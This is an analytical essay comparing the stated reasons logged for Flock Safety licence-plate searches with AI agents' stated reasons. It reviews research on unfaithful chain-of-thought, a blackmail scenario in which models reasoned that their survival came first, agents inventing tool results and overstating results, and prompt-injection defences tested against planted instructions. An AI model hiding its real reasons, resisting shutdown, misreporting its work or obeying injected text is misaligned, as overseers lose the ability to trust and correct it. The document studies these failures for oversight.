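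Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* presents the filter as simple and automatic, and promises to update it as state laws change. The filter probably stops some honest mistakes. An officer in another state who didn't know about the Illinois law and wrote "immigration" as the reason would get no data from Illinois.

An officer who knows about the filter can avoid it by using another word. The ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that the system accepted "investigation" and "hehehe" as search reasons. In July 2025, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon agreed with Flock that it would apply similar filters to his state's data. In October, after his staff looked into the filters further, he said they were easy to circumvent and called the agreement "meaningless".

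The filter also gave officers an incentive to hide a forbidden purpose, because stating it truthfully lost them access to the data, while writing "investigation" for the same search got them the results. Sato's proposed standard for AI agents creates a similar incentive when a refusal lists the fields the agent should change.

### The offence menu and the shorter logs

In December 2025, Flock Safety began requiring officers to choose at least one offence from a menu before every search. The menu's categories are based on the FBI's crime statistics system. In *Policy Pulse*, the company argues that accountability also depends on how officers document their intent when they search, and that the menu makes them declare the specific offence under investigation.

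Thomas (2025), writing for Flock in *Offense Type Dropdown*, explains that officers can choose several offences from the dropdown. The free-text reason becomes optional unless their agency requires it, but an officer who chooses "Other" must write one. An agency's administrator can decide which categories appear, except where the law requires all of them. Thomas expects the dropdown to make records more consistent and oversight clearer without slowing officers down.

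The menu prevents officers from entering only a full stop as the reason for a search. It also lets an auditor count searches by offence and an agency apply a rule to them. But it could make the records look better without making them more accurate. Even if every officer went on searching for the same things, the share of entries with only "investigation" would fall sharply, because each search would now have an offence attached.

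From the start, EFF warned that officers could use the choice of a crime to obscure a dubious search, and the ACLU observed that the menu simply offers police a list of acceptable purposes. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had objected to the FBI's menu because its categories left out the facts of the case. An offence category such as "burglary" leaves them out too, because it does not explain why the officer thought a particular car was involved.

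The menu did not end careless entries either. Alajaji and Maass (2026) published more of EFF's records in September, in *The High Crime of "LMAO"*. According to TechSpot's summary, *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO" and "idk"*, jokes and random keystrokes appear from about 2023 into 2026, and many officers now choose "Other". That option requires a written reason, but the reason is a safeguard only if somebody reads it.

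At the same time, Flock reduced what other agencies could see. Colwell (2025), in *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, told police customers that network audits would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description or the free-text reason. The audits would still include the searching agency, the date, the offence type and a search identifier. Colwell said the aims were to protect active investigations and officers' safety. Thomas's article, published a day later, still lists free-text reasons among the contents of network audits, so Flock's descriptions conflict.

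Colwell gave 31 January 2026 as the planned date, but plates began to disappear from search logs before then. Have I Been Flocked's *Florence, KY Oct 2025–Jan 2026* counts the entries in one Kentucky city's log. In the 47th week of 2025, the log had 253,239 searches for 66,642 different plates. Four weeks later, it had 175,531 searches for four different plates.

Removing the plates protects both people under investigation and innocent people whom police have looked up. But an agency that shares its cameras can no longer see that an outside officer has searched for the same car a hundred times. Flock could have replaced each plate and each officer's name with a random code that stayed the same across searches. The agency could then have seen the repeated searches without learning whose car it was.

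### Case numbers and case files

Flock has let agencies require a case number since July 2025. In August 2026, a week after the Washington Post published its findings on stalking, Flock announced that every agency would have to require one by 1 January 2027. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, report that the officer will enter a code from the department's own records system to tie the search to a specific case. Officers can override the requirement in an emergency, and the system will flag the override for review.

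TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason before searching* reports that Flock told Senator Josh Hawley, who was investigating the company, that free-text reasons had not always been specific enough. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said he had hoped local lawmakers would make the optional safeguards compulsory. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the change but saw no reason why Flock had not designed the system that way from the start.

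Langley also argues that the logs have already proved useful. He says the stalking cases show that Flock "actually found cops that abused their power". The ACLU replies that the number of officers caught means little without knowing how many were misusing the system, because the logs might have exposed 95 percent of them or 5 percent. Flock cannot provide that figure. It told Hawley that it keeps no single count of confirmed misuse and leaves its customers to judge whether a search was justified.

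The ACLU's main objection is that an officer supplies the case number, just as an officer supplied the reason. The officer could enter a false number, or a wrong one that looks like a mistake. Civil rights lawyers told the ACLU that police sometimes enter incorrect case numbers for body-camera footage they want to bury. An outsider learns nothing from even a correct number without the investigative file, and no journalist could request the file for every search in a log. The ACLU still wants agencies to log purposes and case numbers as standard practice, but it does not consider them a sufficient check on the power to track people's cars.

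To compare a search with its case file, a reviewer would check that the case exists, that it was open when the officer ran the search, that the officer had some part in it, and that the file explains the interest in this particular car. Software connected to the records system could do most of the first three checks. The last requires someone to read the file, and it is the check that would catch an officer who entered the case number of a real burglary while looking for a former partner.

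A shop could face the same problem with its refund agent. The agent might export 12,000 addresses and give "order 4417" as the reason. The order number would be valid, but only one of the addresses would belong to the customer, and a program would have to compare the order with the export to discover this. That is easier than checking a search against a police file, because an order has a field for the customer's name, whereas a detective's notes usually do not say in advance which cars will matter.

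Flock is also making its Audit Assistance tool compulsory. The tool, introduced in April 2026, checks for unusual behaviour, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night, without relying on the officer's stated reason. About a third of agencies had used it while it was optional. In August, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, dismissed six employees accused of offences that included searching for friends and family, and said that Flock's voluntary audit function had alerted it.

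Flock keeps the tool's criteria secret so that officers cannot learn to avoid them. Isaacs wants evidence that the tool works before any department uses it in place of human auditors, and the ACLU has called for an independent evaluation. Someone also has to act on the alerts, but in some towns the police chief administers the Flock account, and some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced criminal charges for misusing Flock.

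## Whether AI models state their real reasons

An AI model can give a false reason for an action without intending to mislead, because its explanation may not match the process that selected the action. By contrast, an officer who enters a real burglary's case number to search for a former partner knows that the reason is false. Researchers have tested how often models' stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect what led to an answer or action. Most of these tests use exam questions, but some recent ones use agents.

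### How reasons and actions come apart

Anything in a model's input can influence its next action, from the manager's instruction to a note on the order. The stated reason may leave out the influences that mattered.

Sometimes a model's answer is in effect fixed before the model writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for such cases with a probe, a simple statistical tool used to predict the final answer from the model's internal state before the written reasoning begins. Where the probe succeeds, the reasoning may justify the answer without having produced it.

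Tool calls can have causes that an agent is unlikely to record. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies an internal signal that affects whether a model calls a tool at all, across different tools and subjects. The agent's standard prompt creates a tendency to make a call, and the content of the user's request can suppress that tendency. If the refund agent exported the addresses partly because its prompt inclined it to use tools, the stated reason "check whether the customer has moved" would be incomplete at best.

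Training can also reward a model for giving reasons that read well. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to intervene and explains what type of intervention is needed. After reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, its explanations matched the expected labels more often. But they agreed little with the model's internal state before it began reasoning, which suggests that the model constructed them while reasoning. The closer match with the labels was therefore not evidence that the explanations had become more faithful.

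### The hint experiment

Nobody can look up a model's real reasons, so researchers plant a known cause and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), adding prompt features that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the answer changes with the planted feature and none of the written reasoning mentions it, the answer cannot depend on that reasoning alone.

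At Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six types of hint. Young's later version of the experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
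3. Count the hint as an influence only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have another AI model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a hint in which the model acknowledges the hint. After correcting for answers that change by chance, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so more detail did not indicate more candor. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

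The test measures only whether the model mentions one particular influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right when an explanation leaves out one cause but describes the others accurately. But a reviewer looking for a planted instruction needs the explanation to mention it.

### Results for newer models

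Young ran the experiment on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and were only weakly related to model size. The rates also varied widely by type of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
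|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules most often, and hints presented as their own earlier answers least often. The second result is a concern for agents, because many of them work from notes on their own earlier steps.

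Young reports much higher rates than Chen and colleagues, even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's experiment and 39 percent in theirs. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two studies, but the choice of judge also affects the rate. When Young had a different set of programs judge the same 10,276 answers, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate.

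Anthropic had written in several system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that such tests no longer worked because newer models rarely followed the hints. The 2026 post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. It describes work that a human designed and an automated research system at Redwood Research carried out. All 30 models it covers, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed some incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely said so. For the newest closed models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning, so the original may have mentioned a hint that the summary left out.

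All 30 models also acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after excluding questions that a model sometimes got right on its own. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. One likely explanation is that a model can easily find a good argument for a correct answer without relying on the hint. A model might likewise not mention a planted instruction to read order 4417, because the refund already gives it a good reason to read the order.

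What a reviewer learns also depends on whether the log contains the model's private reasoning, its visible answers, or both. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. The model acknowledged the hint only in its private reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5 percent, in both in about a third, and in neither in 11.8 percent.

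This doesn't show that the models were hiding anything. Young's prompts, for example, asked them to select an answer, not to list what influenced it. But a purpose record is also a short text written for others to read, and some proposed formats exclude the model's private reasoning. An organization that stores only the stated reason may be keeping a less informative record than the private reasoning would provide.

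### Whether agents do what they say

*When Agents Look the Same* (2026) sorts mismatches between an agent's stated intention and its tool call into four types. The refund agent could produce each type as follows.

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Announces a single address lookup, then runs the export |
| Wrong arguments | Announces an $18 refund, then issues one for $1,800 |
| Omission | Announces an address check and never makes it |
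| Unannounced action | Runs the export without having mentioned it |

A program can compare an agent's text with its tool call to find most cases where the agent announces one action and takes another. This comparison cannot find a wrong reason for a correctly announced action.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these two problems by having agents play poker. Some agents had to reason about their hand, write their decision on a labelled line and then act. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its written decision in 0.7 percent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 1.8 percent and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4 percent. When Wang instead used a simple program to extract the decision from the free text, the apparent mismatch was 26.4 percent for Haiku and 22 percent for Flash-Lite. The program often picked an option the agent had mentioned and rejected. A shop that wants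 to check its agent's intentions automatically should therefore record the intended action in its own field.

The agents were less reliable at drawing conclusions from their own reasoning. Wang had them write down their equity (roughly their chance of winning) and the pot odds (the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in). Wang also had them restate a rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

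In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under its rule, Haiku should have raised, because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217, but it called and described its hand as marginal. Haiku misapplied its own rule in this way in 11.3 percent of decisions, nearly always by choosing the more cautious action. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied its rule in 3.1 percent of decisions. In a further test, instructing Haiku to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved its error rate.

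An agent that declares its reasoning "RULE_BASED" under Sato's format could make the same mistake, and only a reviewer who had the rule and the inputs would notice. In other cases, a reviewer can see the conflict from the text alone. *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines a measure for cases where an agent's reasoning explicitly mentions a risk but the agent still makes the forbidden tool call.

### Changing the reason to see whether the action changes

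If a stated reason causes an action, changing the reason should change the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies this test to systems that control machines. For example, if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in a driving system's reasoning, the system should steer differently if it acts on that reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies a similar test to agents that work in text, replacing one step of the reasoning with a contradictory thought, running the agent again from that point and comparing the final answers.

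A model may ignore a sentence inserted into its reasoning if it would never have written that sentence itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. The inserted sentences expressed, for example, doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts had little effect on what the model eventually did. The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model itself generate many possible next sentences and chose one with the desired meaning, and in some cases the blackmail stopped altogether. An experiment with handwritten edits can therefore make reasoning look less important than it is.

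They also asked which parts of the reasoning led to blackmail. For each of four models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and regenerated the rest of the text 100 times from each sentence. Some of the original reasoning contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive. These statements were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed the mix of outcomes. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the victim a threat, had more influence.

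The experiment covers only one blackmail scenario and four models, but it fits Wang's result. An agent's stated next action may be better evidence than its stated motives. For the address export, "I will download the full customer list" would be more useful to a reviewer than "to check whether the customer has moved".

A shop could run the same test on its refund agent by removing the sentence about the customer having moved, letting the agent continue many times and counting how often it still exported the list. If it did so as often as with the sentence left in, the sentence probably wasn't the reason. With 100 reruns per sentence, a 30-sentence chain of thought would need 3,000 reruns, so the test suits investigating an incident or checking an agent before use. The shop would also have to use a copy of its systems, or the test itself would export the addresses.

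**A hint can influence the whole text.** Macar and colleagues also studied reasoning that followed a hint without mentioning it. They took 40 such examples from one model, copied the first part of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The model reached the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the text, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. A reviewer reading a single record is unlikely to notice this because no sentence is obviously wrong.

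### Reasons given before and after acting

Stating a purpose before acting, as Sato requires, does not necessarily make the statement more faithful. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compared models that explained an answer before giving it with models that explained it afterwards, and found that explaining first did not improve faithfulness. This was perhaps because the models could answer without reasoning first. Some questions tested simple common sense, such as whether a lipstick or a pig fits in a pocket.

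That comparison used questions, not tool calls, and the accounts agents give afterwards have their own problems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that make up a tool's result instead of calling the tool, and warns that a clean, confident account can rest on such a failure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and that their write-ups overstated the results. A reviewer can check an overstated result against the data, but a reason invented after the action is harder to expose. Recording the reason before the action is therefore still worthwhile, even if it is no more faithful.

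### When stated reasoning is informative

Written reasoning should reveal more when the model cannot do the task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in August 2025 by giving models clues to difficult maths problems they could not solve. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work to get it, such as counting the letters in a phrase and adding 4,002. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* reports that only three of the 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue had plausibly unfaithful reasoning.

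This figure depends on a relaxed definition. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. A model could pass by showing its calculation even if it invented a source for the sum, such as a dream. When METR required the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. A purpose record that met only the relaxed definition could show a reviewer what the agent worked out but be wrong about where the idea came from.

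METR also had another model read the solver's reasoning, but not the original prompt, and judge whether the solver had used a clue. It detected 99.3 percent of the runs that used one and cleared 96.2 percent of those that did not. At that error rate, a log of 10,000 innocent actions would produce 380 false alarms. The runs with clues also involved problems too hard for the solver, while the others involved problems it could sometimes solve, so the detector may have benefited from the difference in difficulty. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns of a related problem in an evaluation where a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well.

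**Predicting what a model will do.** Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour in a similar case. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. A second model then predicts the first one's decision about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is

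(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raised accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the score would be 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3, or 30 percent of the possible improvement.

The 18 models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 11 and 37 percent. Their explanations worked slightly better than other models' explanations of the same answers, which suggests that they contain some knowledge an outsider lacks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human readers as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

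But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle sounded reasonable but did not predict this second choice.

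The tests involved yes-or-no decisions, not tool calls, but a shop could adapt them. If the agent's stated reason for exporting addresses is to check whether a customer has moved, the shop can run it on a test order showing that the customer confirmed the address that morning. If the agent still exports the addresses, the stated reason is probably wrong or incomplete. This takes only a few extra runs, far fewer than regenerating every sentence.

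Reading an agent's reasoning can also reveal misconduct that its actions do not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, cautions that the advantage may not last as training changes or models grow larger.

### What training does to stated reasons

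Training that rewards only correct answers does not seem to make models much more open about their reasons. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, this training raised faithfulness modestly at first and then stopped helping. When models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Penalising bad stated reasons during training can make the stated reasons less revealing, and OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind on its models' chains of thought.

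Developers often train models to reason more briefly to save computation. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that this does not always make the reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor.

However, newer models are not necessarily easier to review. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as reporting a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well others can monitor its chain of thought. A shop that tested its refund agent's reasons on one model would have to test them again after switching to another, even if the agent still handled refunds just as well.

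## Checking an agent's actions against its assigned task

An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so some developers have stopped relying on it. They take the purpose from the principal's request and have separate software judge whether each action fits that purpose. In the refund example, the software would compare the export of 12,000 addresses with the manager's instruction to refund $18 on order 4417.

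Most of these tools began as defences against prompt injection. A hijacked agent usually does something its principal never asked for, so comparing its actions with the request can expose an attack even when the planted instruction looks harmless. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to prepare one dish on a menu. The menu's footer contains an instruction to add instructions and cost breakdowns for every other dish. A filter for dangerous content would probably let that instruction through, even though following it does nothing for the user's request.

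### A policy for each task

Like mission-bound authorization, Conseca turns the principal's task into limits on what the agent may do. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe the system, which they developed at Google. It works in five steps:

1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. A language model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as the user's name and the date. It does not see the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could hide instructions.
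3. The model writes a policy. For each tool, this states whether the agent may use it, what the arguments may contain, and why.
4. The agent proposes an action, and an ordinary program compares it with the policy.
5. The program runs the action, or refuses it and returns the policy's reason so that the agent can try something else.

The program in step 4 applies fixed rules, so text hidden in an email cannot cause an exception. The reasons given in the policy are also useful to a reviewer. They explain the rules rather than the agent's individual actions, but the model writes them before anyone outside could influence it.

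In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer her urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, to addresses at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids it to delete anything. The stated reason requires the recipient to be on a list of known users, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. The agent could also put "urgent" in the subject line of a reply to a trivial message. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave experts to check that the reasons match the rules, and let developers ask the user to approve the policy first.

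They tested a prototype on 20 office tasks of their own, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model, and averaged five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes to files or email | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column is based on a single planted email, which contained a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, "perform the tasks in urgent emails". The agent completed fewer tasks with Conseca than without restrictions, partly because Conseca's policies blocked steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file for a summary,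 and the agent could not find another way to complete the task.

Conseca also checks each action separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hijacked agent could predict the policy and reach a forbidden goal through a series of permitted actions.

### The refund under a written policy

For the manager's instruction, Conseca might write a policy like this:

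| Tool | Allowed | Limit on arguments | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read order | Yes | Order 4417 | The refund concerns this order |
| Issue refund | Yes | Order 4417, at most $18 | The manager named this sum |
| Export addresses | No | None needed | A refund to one customer does not require a customer list |

The program would block the export, which the agent doesn't need to make the refund. It would also block a $900 refund requested in the order's notes, which Sato's sample policy might have permitted.

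But the agent could issue the $18 refund ten times, because each call stays within the limit and the program does not count them. The policy could also block a legitimate payment. If the notes correctly said that the customer had moved and wanted a cheque sent to a new address, the policy would still block it, because the model that wrote the policy was not given the notes. The agent would then have to ask the manager, which seems reasonable for a payment to a new address.

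### Asking a model about each step

Task Shield has a language model judge the agent's steps as they happen. It first extracts the tasks in the user's messages. It then extracts every instruction from the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies, and scores how much each one contributes to each of the user's tasks, from 0 to 1. For an instruction *e* and user tasks *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the total is

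*C*(*e*) = *c*(*e*, *t*₁) + … + *c*(*e*, *t*ₙ).

If the total for a tool call is 0, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's tasks.

This standard is lenient because any score above 0 passes. If a user wants to share a project budget, Jia and colleagues would give a medium score to a search of recent files, because it is a reasonable attempt to find the document. The address export could earn a low score as an attempt to find out where the customer lives, and it would then pass. The score measures whether a step helps, but not whether it uses far more data than necessary. Adding the scores together also makes it easier for an action to pass when the user has given the agent several tasks.

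Meta's *AlignmentCheck* uses a model to compare the agent's whole run, including its reasoning, with the user's stated objective. The tool is part of a larger security package that Meta uses in production, but *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the alignment checks as "still experimental".

Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial* includes a sample verdict on an agent that books an appointment and emails a confirmation, as the user asked, then tries to attach a malicious file. The checker describes what the agent did, explains why the attachment is unrelated to the task, and refers the case to a person. The reviewer therefore gets an explanation that didn't come from the agent. However, this explanation is also a model's output, and a plausible but false reason in the agent's reasoning might mislead the checker too.

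OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* compares each call with the user's goal before it runs, then checks the data the call returns. It outputs the goal, the action, a short description and its confidence that the two do not match, which would all be useful in a purpose record. It flags a bank transfer after a question about the weather, but not reasonable actions that are just "suboptimal". The address export might pass as one of those. The check on returned data would be more likely to catch it, because that check looks for private data unrelated to the request, and 11,999 of the addresses would be unrelated.

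### Forbidden actions and actions that depend on context

In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) specifies what a checking system should do but does not build one. The system would keep the original request, every earlier action and its output, and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. It would use these to sort actions into categories.

| Category | What the system does | Example |
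|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Blocks the action in any context | Deleting a company's live database |
| Normally allowed | Blocks it if it conflicts with the request | Emailing an outsider after reading customers' personal data |
| Normally denied | Allows it, or asks a person, if it clearly fits the request | Deleting records after the user asked to clean up test data |
| Unclear | Suspends it until more information arrives | Changing login credentials outside the usual maintenance hours |

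The first category protects against persuasive stories. If an attacker claims that the chief executive urgently needs the database deleted, the claim does not affect the system's decision. The export belongs in the second category, because Errico's signs of conflict include a bulk operation during a request for a single lookup. A system that stores earlier actions could also detect the tenth $18 refund.

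### When the request is vague

If the manager had written only "sort out this customer", Conseca would have to infer whether that meant a refund of some unknown amount, a corrected address or an apology. A strict policy might leave the agent unable to help, while a loose one might allow a refund of up to the full value of the order. If the order was worth $1,000, the planted request for $900 would then pass. A model that judged each step would have the same difficulty, because a $900 refund is a plausible way to sort out a customer.

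Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "complete my to-do list". The agent must open the list to learn that the tasks are paying the electricity bill and buying groceries, so it has to follow instructions it finds in data. Prompt injection exploits the same behaviour. If an attacker added a task to the list, the checker could not use the user's request to tell that task from the others. Conseca had the same problem in the one task where it allowed the planted forwarding request, because the user had told the agent to follow any instructions in urgent emails.

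A practical answer is to use Errico's fourth category, suspending the payment and asking the manager how much to refund. The reply makes the task precise and gives a later reviewer an amount to compare with the payment. To keep the manager from approving requests automatically, the shop could reserve such questions for payments and actions involving large amounts of data.

### Results on attack tests

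Researchers usually test these tools on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attackers' instructions planted in the data that the agent's tools return. It contains 97 user tasks and 35 attackers' goals, according to *The Agent Knew* (2026). An attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports results for the whole LlamaFirewall package, which also includes a filter for malicious prompts. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested newer models on 27 of AgentDojo's attack tasks, with and without software that enforced an audit step's verdict.

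| Defence | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | GPT-4o | 47.7% | 2.1% |
| LlamaFirewall | Ten models | 17.6% | 1.7% |
| Enforced audit | GPT-5.5 | 50.7% | 2.5% |
| Enforced audit | Grok-4 | 76.8% | 47.3% |

The rows cover different attacks and models, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Grok-4 did poorly because it hedged its criticisms, and the software often could not extract a clear decision to stop. A checker therefore needs a separate field for its verdict, just as an agent needs one for its intended action.

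Task Shield also raised the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed, from 50.1 to 69.8 percent under attack and from 69.1 to 73.2 percent without an attack. Jia and colleagues ran each task only once and acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the defence might do better.

The AgentDojo test set may now be too easy. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter on tools' replies that missed only 0.47 percent of AgentDojo's attacks and raised no false alarms. *StepGuard* (2026) says that a newer test set, AgentDyn, has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. On such a test, a defence that rejects every instruction it finds in data would also stop the agent from doing its job.

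*SecFid*, from the University of Illinois, tested defences in 252 scenarios with tools. They scored 94 to 100 percent on security but only 32 to 73 percent on preserving legitimate content.

Good results on AgentDojo also do not carry over well to company data. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several checkers on AgentDojo and on 302 tasks based partly on activity at Uber, where most of them worked. Their own system caught all 38 attacks on AgentDojo but only 28 of the 42 in the company tasks. A version of LlamaFirewall caught 37 of the AgentDojo attacks and 8 of those in the company tasks. Their description of that version mentions a prompt classifier and fixed rules, so it may not have included AlignmentCheck.

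These tests mainly measure deliberate attacks and policy violations. A low attack success rate shows little about whether a checker would notice an export caused by bad planning or by the limits of the shop's address tool.

### The arithmetic of review

Off-purpose actions are probably rare, so even a checker with a low false alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are off-purpose. A checker that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 actions will raise 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Reviewers then have 10,094 flags to read, and fewer than one in a hundred is correct.

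In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are off-purpose, *d* the share of those the checker catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table shows the results of this formula for the same million actions and includes two checkers with published rates. AlignmentCheck caught 83 percent of attacks in Meta's own test data, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*. OpenAI's default model caught 98.6 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

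| Checker | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| AlignmentCheck's rates | 83 | 24,998 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's rates | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |

The published rates come from test conversations and might be better or worse on a company's real actions. A good score on OpenAI's test set can also be misleading because half of its 1,000 samples were misaligned. At these rates, about 99 percent of the checker's flags in the test would be real, compared with about 1 percent in the example above.

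If a reviewer needs two minutes for each flag, the first checker would create about 336 hours of work a day, enough for 42 people working eight hours each, while the second would create six and a half hours. Catching the last 5 percent of off-purpose actions would add only five real flags a day, so a company with this many actions would do better to reduce false alarms first.

A false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent is hard to demonstrate. The system built by Li and colleagues raised no false alarms on 260 harmless company tasks, but a checker with a true rate of 1 percent would also raise none on 260 tasks about 7 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.01 percent, a company would have to check about 30,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

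False alarms are more disruptive when the checker blocks actions instead of flagging them for later review. The company tasks averaged 28.5 tool calls. If a checker wrongly blocked 1 percent of calls at random, it would interrupt about a quarter of such tasks.

Li and colleagues reduce false alarms with a second check. A quick first model clears sessions that are plainly harmless and passes the rest to a slower one. Two independent checkers that each wrongly flag 1 percent of actions would both wrongly flag only 0.01 percent. Two similar models reading the same log would probably share many mistakes, so the second model gets further evidence, including the source code of the tools and the company's security rules. Without the source code, the share of attacks it caught fell from 67 to 57 percent.

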